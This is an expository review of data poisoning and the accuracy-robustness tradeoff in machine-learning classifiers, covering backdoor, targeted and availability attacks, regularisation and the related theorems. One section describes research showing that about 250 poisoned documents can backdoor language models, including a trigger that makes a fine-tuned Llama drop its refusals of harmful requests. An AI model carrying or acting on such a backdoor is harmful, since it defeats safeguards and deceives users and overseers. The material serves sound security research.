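Attackers with different aims can use the same two-level formulation with different scores. An attacker who wants to reduce overall accuracy, such as the sender of a dictionary attack, maximises the average loss on clean validation data. Researchers call this an availability attack or indiscriminate poisoning. The owner can notice it because the classifier gets visibly worse.

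In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to change the label of one chosen input without changing any other predictions. The focused attack on a competitor's order comes close to this. The owner may see no change in test error, since a single input hardly affects it.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data that later triggers a label of the attacker's choice. A spammer might get some emails containing an odd string of characters into the training set under the label "legitimate", and then add the string to later advertisements. Tests on ordinary emails miss the backdoor because those emails do not contain the string.

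Clean training data also weaken some of these attacks more than others. In an availability attack, clean examples throughout the input space work against the false ones. But a well-chosen backdoor trigger appears in no clean example, so the clean data don't correct what the classifier learns about it from the attacker's examples.

### Do more flexible classifiers suffer more?

Demontis and colleagues tested whether classifiers that can fit their training data more closely are easier to poison. They trained four algorithms, each once with strong and once with weak regularisation: a linear SVM, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, logistic regression, and ridge classification, which fits a linear score by least squares. The task was to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s with 500 clean training images. The attacker knew everything about the classifier and added up to 125 false images, or 20% of the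 resulting training set.

The weakly regularised version of each algorithm had the larger poisoning slope, and the attack harmed it more. Over ten random splits of the data, the difference was statistically significant for all four algorithms. A second test, on photographs of faces with 300 training images, showed the same pattern, but the difference was not significant for logistic regression (p = 0.10). Successful attacks on weakly regularised SVMs needed only slight changes to the digits, while those on strongly regularised SVMs needed changes large enough to see.

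The mathematics partly explains this relationship. For small changes, the most an attacker can add to the loss is about the size of the change times the size of the slope, so a gradient-based attack should do better where the slope is steep. The experiment adds evidence that the relationship still holds for large attacks, where this approximation could have failed.

The result does not extend to comparisons between algorithms. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were quite robust to the false digits even though they are very flexible. Neural networks also held up well when the attacker had optimised the digits against strongly regularised linear classifiers. Demontis and colleagues suggest that such models can fit a few odd examples without changing their predictions for the rest. But both tests used false examples made for other classifiers, so an attack designed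 for these models might have done more damage. In 2019 nobody had an efficient availability attack designed for neural networks, or any gradient-based one for random forests.

### Flexible models and backdoors

Memorising odd examples may protect a model's overall accuracy, but a backdoor attacker wants the model to memorise poisoned ones. *Backdoor learning curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) measured how readily classifiers do so. The researchers increased the weight of the poisoned examples from 0 to 1 over a series of training runs, and plotted the loss on test images that contained the trigger. If the loss falls steeply at first, the classifier learns the backdoor quickly. The initial slope is a sum of influence-function values, so it measures how sensitive the loss on those images is to the poisoned examples.

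The first experiments used linear and Gaussian-kernel classifiers on pairs of classes, such as the digits 7 and 1 or photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, with 1,500 training images per pair. Poisoned images made up 1%, 10% or 20% of the data. Weakly regularised classifiers learned the backdoor faster, sometimes quickly even with 1% poison. With 10% poison, some strongly regularised classifiers still labelled clean images accurately but mostly ignored the trigger. When the trigger was larger or more visible, fewer settings kept accuracy on clean images while resisting the backdoor.

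To learn a trigger in the corner of an image, a linear classifier has to put large coefficients on the pixels there. Regularisation discourages this by penalising large coefficients. Accordingly, Cinà and colleagues found that many of the training examples that most influenced individual predictions contained the trigger when classifiers were weakly regularised, whereas the most influential examples for strongly regularised classifiers did not.

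In the second set of experiments, the researchers took two neural networks already trained on other images, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, and trained them further on ten classes of photographs. Attack success in the table is how often the network gave the attacker's label to an image with the trigger.

| Network | Poisoned share | Passes through the data | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
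|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5% | 10 | 42% | 95.9% |
| ResNet18 | 5% | 50 | 53% | 97.4% |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 10 | 72% | 97.8% |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 50 | 81% | 98.8% |
| ResNet18 | 15% | 10 | 88% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 | 15% | 50 | 89% | 97.2% |
| ResNet50 | 15% | 10 | 94% | 98.3% |
| ResNet50 | 15% | 50 | 95% | 98.9% |

The larger network and longer training both helped the attacker with 5% poison, but they mattered much less with 15%, when every version was highly vulnerable. At each share of poison, the networks that were more accurate on clean images were also easier to attack. The slope did not reliably indicate how vulnerable a network was. With the smallest change in weight, it was between 0.995 and 0.9995 for all eight versions, on a scale that ends at 1, although attack success ranged from 42% to 95%.

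### A fixed number of documents can be enough

These experiments express the number of false examples as a share of the training data, so the same share means more false examples in a larger training set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether attacking a large language model requires more false examples as its training data grows. These models predict the next piece of text instead of assigning an input to one of a few classes, but they also learn from examples that outsiders may be able to influence.

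The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The attacker's aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

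The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter one. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 marked a noticeable breakdown, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

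Larger models learn more from each example, which might have offset the additional clean data. But Souly and colleagues also held the model fixed and varied the data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo.

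The rare words in a spam filter suggest a simple explanation. If a string appears only in the attacker's emails, those emails alone determine its spam score, however many other emails the filter has learned from. A language model is far more complicated, but text without the trigger may likewise do little to weaken the trigger's effect. The 2kb limit for kernel classifiers depends on the share of data replaced, but it does not contradict this result, because Bousquet and Elisseeff's calculation does not cover neural networks of this kind.

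The timing of the poison also mattered. In another experiment, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed more densely into the batches that the model processes at each training step. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. Further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor.

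The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour, and a more complex one may need more. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant.

### Why some datasets resist poisoning

The amount of clean data matters more in an attack on overall accuracy, because the false examples have to outweigh it. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Suya, Zhang and colleagues tested four leading attacks on undefended linear SVMs and logistic regression, where the attacker could add false examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The four attacks usually did similar damage to the same dataset, but the damage varied greatly between datasets, even with the same limit on false examples. The table shows the worst result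 for SVMs.

| Task | Error before the attack | Increase in error, percentage points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Income level from census data | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
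| Spam in the Enron emails | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| The same emails without borderline cases | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns describe the data along the direction in which the clean classifier's score changes. Separation is the distance between the two class averages, and spread is the typical variation within each class. The permitted range is the distance between the most extreme false examples the attacker may add. This range is only about four to seven times the separation in the digit tasks but about 100 times in the email tasks, so a single false email can lie very far on the wrong side of the boundary.

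A short proof by Suya and colleagues explains why both ratios should matter. Training selects the classifier with the smallest total loss on the clean and false data together. The clean classifier was also available, so the poisoned classifier's total loss cannot be higher than the clean classifier's total loss on the same data. This gives

error after poisoning ≤ clean loss + ε × largest possible loss on a false example,

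where ε is the number of false examples divided by the number of clean ones, and both losses on the right belong to the clean classifier. Well-separated classes keep the first term small, and a narrow permitted range keeps the second term small. If the clean loss is 0.05, ε is 3% and no false example can have a loss above 5, the error cannot exceed 20%. If a false example can have a loss of 100, the limit is 305%, which guarantees nothing.

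Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack in a simplified setting with two Gaussian classes and a single measurement. The attacker needs false examples only at the two ends of the permitted range, each with the wrong label. If the range is wide enough, these examples can make the classifier give each class the other's label. Otherwise, they can only shift the boundary.

A classifier's error before an attack is a poor guide to its vulnerability. Removing borderline emails cut the initial error from 2.9% to 0.2% but left the classifier just as easy to poison. The census classifier was wrong about one person in five before the attack, yet the attack raised its error by only 3.2 percentage points. However, the two ratios match the increase in error for the census data only when they exclude people the clean classifier had already misclassified. The comparison also covers only seven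 datasets, two of which are nearly the same.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied the ratios for a single task by training linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships using features from neural networks of different quality. Features from better networks separated the classes more clearly and reduced the damage from poisoning. The correlation between each ratio and the increase in error was −0.98. A dataset's resistance to poisoning therefore depends on the features the classifier receives as well as on the raw images or emails.

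### One chosen input

For a targeted attacker, the dataset's average vulnerability matters less than the position of the one input being targeted. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can change training labels but not the examples themselves. It considers the smallest number of changes after which some linear classifier fits all the altered labels and also gives the target the attacker's label. In one case, with a training set of more than a thousand handwritten digits, changing two labels from 0 to 4 was enough for some such classifier to label a test image of a 0 as a 4.

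Finding this number exactly is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large dataset. Gupta and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower limit. For the upper limit, they add more copies of the target, with the attacker's label, than there are real training examples. They then train a classifier on this data and count the original examples it gets wrong. Changing those labels would make the data agree with the classifier. For the lower limit, they split the data into small groups, solve the problem exactly for each group and add up the results.

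Across 15 datasets, the average upper limit ranged from about 1% of the training labels for the digits to about 31% for loan applications. In the census data, nearly 60% of the test inputs had an upper limit of around 3%. The lower limit was zero for more than half of the test inputs in that data but above 500 labels for 5%.

These numbers do not directly measure how many labels an attacker needs. The training algorithm may not find a suitable linear classifier even if one exists. When the researchers changed the selected labels in the digit data and retrained, the target received the attacker's label in only 17% of cases. The upper limit can also be far too high, because it includes examples that a linear classifier would get wrong without any attack. For a set of short film reviews, the limit averaged 1,758 labels out of 6,920. An earlier method that uses the victim's loss function selected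 an average of only 67 labels per target for nearly all the targets, and changing them worked 61% of the time.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured attack success directly on neural networks. Their attacker alters 1% of the training images too slightly for people to notice and leaves the labels unchanged. The researchers tried to make a ResNet-18 network assign each of 100 test images of aeroplanes to each of nine wrong classes, with eight attempts per combination of image and class. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average. It worked every time for 59% of the combinations, but less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

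To predict which images are vulnerable, Xu and colleagues trained the network 100 times on clean data from different random starting points and recorded how often it classified each test image correctly across every pass through the data. Images that it classified correctly almost throughout training were harder to attack. Among aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 most consistently classified images and 94% of the time on the 50 least consistent ones. The network's confidence at the end of training did not predict vulnerability. In one comparison, two groups of images both had an average confidence above 99.8%, but the attack succeeded on 47% of one group and 91% of the other.

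These comparisons use only the most and least consistent images. In a random sample of 200 aeroplanes, the correlation between consistency and attack success was only −0.14 for the same attack and −0.51 for another. Some of the least consistent images may also have needed no attack, because the clean network already misclassified them. On a dataset with 200 classes and only 500 training images per class, the pattern disappeared, and in some tests the least consistent images were the hardest to attack. The researchers think the network had not learned these classes well enough for its consistency to mean much.

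Consistency across training runs is different from sensitivity to training data. All 100 runs used the same clean data and differed only in their random starting points. An image whose label depends on the starting point probably lies near a boundary, where a small change in the data could also flip the label, but the experiment did not separately measure the effect of changing the data.

### Algorithm, data and target

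In the midpoint classifier, the contributions of the algorithm, the data and the target can be separated exactly. Adding one false example with the value x to the first class moves the boundary to 2 + x/200. To change the label of a second-class input at position v, the attacker therefore needs a value above 200 × (v − 2). This is 20 for an input at 2.1 and 200 for an input at 3. The factor of 200 comes from the algorithm, which takes averages, and from the number of training examples, while v − 2 is the target's distance from the original boundary. The data source may also limit x. If a sensor cannot read above 8, only about 0.2% of inputs are at risk from this attack.

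In real classifiers, the algorithm, the data and the target all strongly affect how well an attack works, but the studies measure their effects on different scales. On the same data with 5% of it poisoned, a larger network and longer training raised a backdoor's success rate from 42% to 81%. For linear SVMs with 3% poison, the damage ranged from 2.4 to 33 percentage points depending on the dataset. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the same attack succeeded 22% of the time on one car image and 99% on another, although the network almost never classified the second image correctly even without poison. No study varied the algorithm, the data and the target together, so the evidence does not support a general ranking.

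Differences between targets matter most when the attacker can alter little of the training data. When Xu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training images, the attack succeeded on 26% of the most consistently classified dogs and 66% of the least consistent ones. At 1%, the figures were 96% and 99%. The differences between the two ResNet networks were also much larger with 5% poison than with 15%.

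## When the most accurate classifier is not the most robust

An attacker who cannot reach the training data can still change the inputs the finished classifier receives. If the attacker shifts the overall statistics of those inputs, the harm depends on the classifier's distributional sensitivity. *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proved that under two conditions, some slightly different classifier is less sensitive than the most accurate one. The owner must then give up some accuracy to reduce the sensitivity.

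### The 2019 theorem

The theorem concerns inputs that are a single number x, such as the length of an email, and belong to one of two classes. Known distributions f₀ and f₁ describe how x varies within each class, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of inputs from each class. The list θ contains the distributions' parameters, such as their means and standard deviations.

Any classifier that takes a single number as input can be described by a set of boundary points y, which divide the number line into intervals that alternate between the two classes. This is true of a neural network as well as a hand-written rule, so the theorem does not depend on the training algorithm.

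The accuracy A(y; θ) is the probability of a correct label. Al Makdah and colleagues define the sensitivity as

S(y; θ) = the largest of |∂A/∂θ₁|, |∂A/∂θ₂|, …

Each derivative measures how fast the accuracy changes when one parameter changes and the boundaries stay fixed. If the largest derivative is 0.03, an attacker who changes that parameter by 0.1 can lower the accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points.

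The most accurate classifier has its boundaries y* at points where p₀f₀ = p₁f₁, so an input on a boundary is equally likely to come from either class. The proof shows that the sensitivity has a nonzero slope there:

1. Accuracy is at its maximum at y*, so its slope with respect to every boundary is zero: ∂A/∂y = 0.
2. If a parameter θⱼ changes slightly, the best boundaries move, and the slope is zero again at their new positions. The direct effect of θⱼ on the slope and the effect of the boundaries' movement must therefore cancel: ∂²A/∂θⱼ∂y + (∂²A/∂y²)(∂y*/∂θⱼ) = 0.
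3. It follows that ∂/∂y (∂A/∂θⱼ) = −(∂²A/∂y²)(∂y*/∂θⱼ). If θⱼ is the parameter with the largest effect on accuracy, the left-hand side is the slope of the sensitivity, apart from its sign.
4. The right-hand side is not zero if accuracy curves downwards around its maximum and the best boundary depends on θⱼ. Moving the boundary in one direction then lowers the sensitivity. The accuracy cannot rise, because it was already at its maximum.

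Assumption A1 is that one parameter has a strictly larger effect than all the others. Step 3 needs this because, if two parameters tie, moving the boundary may reduce one's effect and increase the other's. Assumption A2 is that at least one boundary meets both requirements in step 4.

The proof also indicates that the first reductions in sensitivity lower accuracy very little. Accuracy is flat at its maximum, so moving a boundary by a small distance δ reduces accuracy in proportion to δ², while sensitivity falls in proportion to δ.

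### A numerical example

Al Makdah and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two equally common Gaussian classes. The first has mean 0 and standard deviation 9, and the second has mean 9 and standard deviation 4. Both classifiers in the table assign inputs between their two boundaries to the second class. They assign inputs above the upper boundary to the first class because it is so spread out that most very high values come from it. The accuracies under attack are averages over 100 simulations with 10,000 inputs each.

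| | Most accurate classifier | Less sensitive alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 3.65 and 18.78 | 1.83 and 20.60 |
| Accuracy without an attack | 0.7891 | 0.7766 |
| Sensitivity | 0.0334 | 0.0201 |
| Accuracy when the second class's standard deviation rises to 7 | 0.6857 | 0.6947 |
| Accuracy when the means become 1 and 7 and the standard deviations 11 and 5.5 | 0.6808 | 0.6939 |

The alternative classifier is 1.25 percentage points less accurate without an attack, but 0.9 points more accurate under one attack and 1.3 points more accurate under the other. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. A compromise with boundaries at 2.77 and 19.67 has an accuracy of 0.7859 and a sensitivity of 0.0269. It achieves about half the reduction in sensitivity and loses a quarter as much accuracy.

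A simpler classifier can also be less sensitive. Keeping only the boundary at 3.65 gives an accuracy of 0.783 and a sensitivity of 0.027. Al Makdah and colleagues suggest that this may explain why linear models sometimes resist attacks better than neural networks.

However, the alternative is less robust against some attacks. Both simulated attacks increased the second class's standard deviation, which is the parameter with the largest effect on the most accurate classifier. The alternative's wider interval reduces that effect from 0.0334 to 0.0201 but increases the effect of the first class's mean from 0.0179 to 0.0201. If an attacker changes only that mean, from 0 to 3, the most accurate classifier gets 73.5% of inputs right and the alternative gets 71.8%.

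### Limits of the theorem

The theorem applies only near the point of maximum accuracy. It does not specify how far the sensitivity can fall or how much accuracy a large reduction would sacrifice. Further away, accuracy and sensitivity can both get worse. For example, widening the alternative classifier's interval any further in the same way lowers its accuracy and raises its sensitivity, because the first class's mean becomes the parameter with the largest effect.

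Assumption A1 can also fail. Al Makdah and colleagues report an example with means 0 and 5 and standard deviations 4 and 3, in which both means have an effect of 0.043, and they found no tradeoff at the point of maximum accuracy. With Gaussian classes, the effects of the two means are always equal in size at this point. Shifting both classes and all the boundaries by the same amount does not change accuracy, and a small shift of the boundaries alone barely changes it when accuracy is at its maximum. A small shift of both means must therefore also have almost no effect, so the effects of the two means are equal and opposite. A1 fails whenever no other parameter has a larger effect.

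For two classes with means 0 and 4 and standard deviation 1, a small shift of the boundary can't make the midpoint classifier less sensitive to an attacker who can change only the means. With the boundary at 2, each mean has an effect of 0.027. Moving the boundary to 2.1 lowers the effect of the first mean to 0.022 but raises that of the second to 0.033, so the sensitivity, which is the larger of the two effects, increases. The only less sensitive boundaries lie below −2 or above 6, where the classifier is right about 51% of the time or less. Al Makdah and colleagues note that a tradeoff remained in their example when they combined all the effects as the square root of the sum of their squares. In the midpoint example, even that measure is lowest at 2 among nearby boundaries, because the two classes are symmetrical.

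The sensitivity also depends on how one describes the distributions. If θ lists variances instead of standard deviations, the second class's variance in the table's example has an effect of only 0.0042 on the most accurate classifier, and the means have the largest effects. The most accurate classifier's sensitivity becomes 0.0179 and the alternative's stays at 0.0201, so their order reverses although neither classifier has changed. To compare classifiers, an owner would need to choose units that reflect how difficult each change is for the attacker.

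Finally, Al Makdah and colleagues explain in the journal version that their attacker changes the whole distribution of inputs, whereas an evasion attacker alters individual inputs. The classifier is not retrained on the changed data, so the theorem does not measure training sensitivity. The closest measure is the term ∂y*/∂θⱼ, which is how far the best boundary would move if the owner refitted it to the changed data, but A2 simply assumes that this movement is not zero.

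A related paper, *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019), studied machines that steer by camera. It found that larger and more varied training sets made performance more robust when the camera's statistics differed from those expected, but limited accuracy under normal conditions.

### Better data can improve both

The theorem is about different classifiers for the same data. When Al Makdah and colleagues compare the most accurate classifiers for different data, the relation reverses, and higher accuracy goes with lower sensitivity.

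Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have the same standard deviation σ, and their means are a distance D apart. The best boundary is halfway between the means. The accuracy is then Φ(D/2σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a value from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 lies below z. If one mean moves and the boundary stays put, the accuracy changes at a rate equal to half the density of that class at the boundary:

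S = 1/(2σ√(2π)) × exp(−D²/(8σ²))

The paper gives the exponent as −D²/2, which appears to be a mistake because it omits the variance. For D = 4 and σ = 1, the sensitivity is 0.00007 with the printed exponent and 0.027 with the formula above. Moving one mean from 4 to 3.9 lowers the accuracy from 97.7% to 97.4%, or about 0.03 per unit, which agrees with the formula above.

The paper's conclusion is still right. With σ = 1, increasing the distance between the means from 2 to 6 raises the accuracy from 84.1% to 99.9% and lowers the sensitivity from 0.121 to 0.002. Few inputs then lie near the boundary, where a small shift could change their labels. Al Makdah and colleagues prove the same relation for a pair of exponential distributions and find it numerically for Gaussians with unequal standard deviations. Suya and colleagues found that poisoning also harmed linear classifiers less when the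 classes were further apart. Finding a more informative measurement may therefore improve both accuracy and robustness.

### Declining to answer

A classifier can also refuse to label uncertain inputs, as SpamBayes does when it marks an email "unsure". In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove that abstaining creates a tradeoff no matter which inputs the classifier declines to label. Abstaining on a wider range of inputs raises its error on normal data and lowers its error under attack.

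This result follows almost directly from the definitions of the two errors, because an abstention counts as an error on normal data but not under attack. Those definitions suit a system that has to give an answer in normal operation. An owner who can easily pass a few uncertain emails to a person may face a much smaller trade-off than the theorem suggests.

### The same conflict in evasion

In evasion the attacker can choose a different change for each input. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, define the robust error as the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified by moving them a distance of at most ε. They split it into two parts:

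robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but are within ε of its decision boundary.

Accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose the numbers between 0 and 1 are divided into strips of width ε, with labels that alternate from strip to strip. A classifier that follows the strips has a natural error of zero, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker who can move any input by ε can always push it into a strip with the other label. A classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its output, so its robust error is only 50%.

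The conflict also appeared in neural networks trained with a penalty for predictions that shift under small changes to the image. In the table, robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classified correctly after a gradient-based attack, so a stronger attack might lower it.

| Weight of the penalty | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: robust accuracy | Digits: accuracy | Digits: robust accuracy |
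|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered accuracy by almost ten percentage points on photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, but by only a quarter of a point on handwritten digits. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the digits are easier to classify.

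### A dispute about definitions

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) argues that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from a faulty definition of adversarial risk. If an alteration turns a picture of a 3 into one that people would read as an 8, a classifier that answers "8" is correct. The paper therefore compares the classifier with a reference, such as human judgement. An alteration counts as adversarial only if it leaves the reference's label unchanged but changes the classifier's answer from right to wrong.

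With this definition, the classifier that follows the strips is perfectly robust, because moving an input into the next strip changes its true label. Suggala and colleagues prove a more general result when the reference is a Bayes classifier, a rule with the highest possible accuracy. If the owner can choose any classifier, every classifier that minimises the natural error plus a multiple of the adversarial error also has the highest possible accuracy.

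Under the old definition, accuracy and robustness stop conflicting only if the classes are so far apart that no alteration of size ε can change the label the Bayes classifier gives an input. Otherwise, a large enough weight on robustness reduces accuracy. One experiment tested this with inputs spread over two squares separated by a gap of width 2, with labels noisy enough that the best possible classifier is wrong 30% of the time. A linear classifier trained against alterations of up to 1 still had an error of 30%, but training against larger alterations could raise the error.

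The right definition depends on whether the classifier's input contains everything that determines the true label. A picture of a digit does, but a spam filter's input may record only which words an email contains. If a spammer rewrites an advertisement until its words look like those of legitimate mail, the recipient has still received an advertisement. Under the new definition, this is an attack if the reference is the recipient, but not if it is the best rule based on those words. The proof does not apply when the reference is the recipient, who has information that the filter lacks. The attacks in the 2019 theorem of Al Makdah and colleagues are similar, since a shifted input keeps its original class even if it lands where the other class is more common.

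Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, attributes some apparently contradictory claims to confusion between definitions of robustness. These definitions compare the classifier's label for an altered input with the true class of the original input, the true class of the altered input, or the classifier's label for the original input. The last comparison ignores accuracy.

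Liu also gives a formula for balanced classes. If A is the accuracy and A* is the share of predictions that stay the same after a disturbance, the accuracy afterwards is A(2A* − 1) + (1 − A*). When both are 90%, this gives 82%. Raising either one increases the result if both are above one half, but if A* is below one half, raising A lowers it. With two classes, the formula in effect assumes that the disturbance flips right and wrong predictions at the same rate. That may suit random noise, but an attacker can flip only the right ones, which would reduce the accuracy in this example to 80%.

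### The "no free lunch" argument

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) rejects a general trade-off between robustness and accuracy, because nobody can manipulate a classifier that labels every possible input correctly. Real classifiers make mistakes on unusual inputs. These inputs rarely occur in test data, so the mistakes hardly affect measured accuracy, but an attacker can look for them.

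Their "no free lunch" theorem assumes that the owner has to choose from a limited family of classifiers, such as linear ones. The best member of the family has an expected loss L on normal data. They consider attacks so effective that even the best member for the altered data has a loss of at least L + α. If an attack occurs with probability q, the owner's expected loss is at least

(1 − q)L + q(L + α) = L + qα

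For example, if L is 5%, α is 10 percentage points and one input in five comes from an attacker, the loss is at least 7%. The bound shows that attacks increase the loss, but not that a more accurate classifier is less robust than a less accurate one in the same family.

A second theorem shows that a richer family of classifiers, such as nonlinear ones, can reduce the loss if the attacker keeps using an attack designed for the simpler family. Because a richer family needs more data to avoid fitting accidental patterns, Papernot and colleagues attribute the tension between accuracy and robustness to limited data. Flexibility may help against evasion but make poisoning easier, since Demontis and colleagues found that weakly regularised classifiers are more vulnerable to poisoning.

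### Is the tradeoff inherent?

For some data distributions, accuracy and robustness conflict no matter how flexible the classifier is or how much training data it has. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how this can happen when accuracy depends on many weak clues. Suppose an email has 1,000 independent features, each with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.1 in spam and −0.1 in legitimate mail. A single feature identifies the class only 54% of the time, but the average of all of them identifies it 99.9% of the time. An attacker who lowers every feature of a spam email by 0.2 gives these features the same distribution as in legitimate mail. If one other feature is right 90% of the time and such small changes cannot reverse it, a robust filter has to rely on that feature, which limits its accuracy to 90%.

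*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) makes a similar argument about shifts in the data. High accuracy often depends on correlations that hold only under the training conditions, and methods that discourage relying on them often lower accuracy under those conditions.

The most accurate and most robust rules can also be the same. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives formulas for both when the classes are Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. For the midpoint classifier with class means 0 and 4, suppose an attacker can move each input by up to 1. If the classes are equally common, the boundary at 2 is both the most accurate and the most robust. If the second class makes up only 10% of inputs, the most accurate boundary is at 2.55 and the most robust is at 3.10. The boundary at 2.55 has an error rate of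 1.2% without an attack and 8.7% under attack, compared with 1.9% and 7.0% for the boundary at 3.10.

With more than one feature, the most accurate and most robust rules can differ even when the classes are balanced. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) studied attackers who can change every feature of an input by up to ε. If the features are independent, the two rules coincide only when every feature that differs between the classes differs by the same amount, and that amount is too large for the attack to erase. Real data are very unlikely to meet this condition. But when ε is small, the loss of accuracy grows in proportion to ε², so halving ε cuts the loss to about a quarter.

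*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proved a related result for a much wider range of distributions. If the owner can choose any classifier and the attacker can move each input by up to ε, the distance between the most robust boundary and the most accurate one is at most proportional to ε when the most accurate boundary is smooth, and at most proportional to √ε when it has corners. The two classes are almost equally likely close to the most accurate boundary, so moving a smooth boundary by a distance of order ε should reduce accuracy only by an amount of order ε².

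Earlier examples of severe conflict between accuracy and robustness often involved linear classifiers. Morris and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran's suggestion that robustness conflicts with simplicity, and that accuracy is lost because the choice of classifiers is too limited. Their theorem supports this for small ε. It is consistent with the example of weak clues, because ε is not small there: the attacker can move each feature by the full distance between the class means.

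The theorem also has a version for finite training sets, but the number of examples it requires grows roughly as 1/ε raised to a power between 1.5 and 3 times the number of features. With ten features and ε = 0.1, this is between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ examples, ignoring constants. Images have thousands of features, so they would require far more.

For a given ε, robust training can reduce accuracy even with unlimited data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for one family of Gaussian problems, this loss of accuracy is a fixed amount, except in a special case where it is zero. This is consistent with the result of Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues, in which the loss is usually above zero but small when ε is small.

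In practice, robust classifiers are often much less accurate than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of 186 image classifiers trained to resist evasion with that of ordinary networks of the same design, or of a related design where no figure for the same one existed. On CIFAR-10, networks trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range in every pixel were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the gap was 17.5 points. Only two robust networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. When only exact matches were counted, the average gap ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 points across the four benchmarks. The ordinary accuracies came from published results, so differences in training data and methods may account for part of the gap.

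Some of these losses are probably avoidable. A 2020 study by Yang and colleagues, cited by Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues, found that the classes in standard image collections are far enough apart for a single classifier to be both as accurate and as robust as possible. On such images, the loss must come from limited training data, the choice of network or the training method.

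## Training methods that react less, and what they cost

An owner who expects poisoning needs a training method that keeps a few false examples from changing the classifier much. The owner can reduce the influence of every example, discard suspicious examples, or train many classifiers so that each example affects only one of them. The owner does not know in advance which examples are false, so all these defences also lose some information from genuine data.

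### Regularisation and its tuning

Stronger regularisation reduces how far a single training example, false or genuine, moves the solution. If the penalty λ is too large, the classifier is too simple to follow the real pattern and makes more errors even when nobody attacks. In the experiments in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, fixing λ too high reduced accuracy on clean data, and fixing it too low left the classifier vulnerable.

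Owners usually choose λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the collected data and tests on the rest. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) points out that this assumes future data will resemble the collected data, and that an attacker can make it differ. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* instead chose λ by the classifier's performance on a small trusted set that the attacker could not alter. The resulting classifiers stayed accurate without an attack and were more robust under attack.

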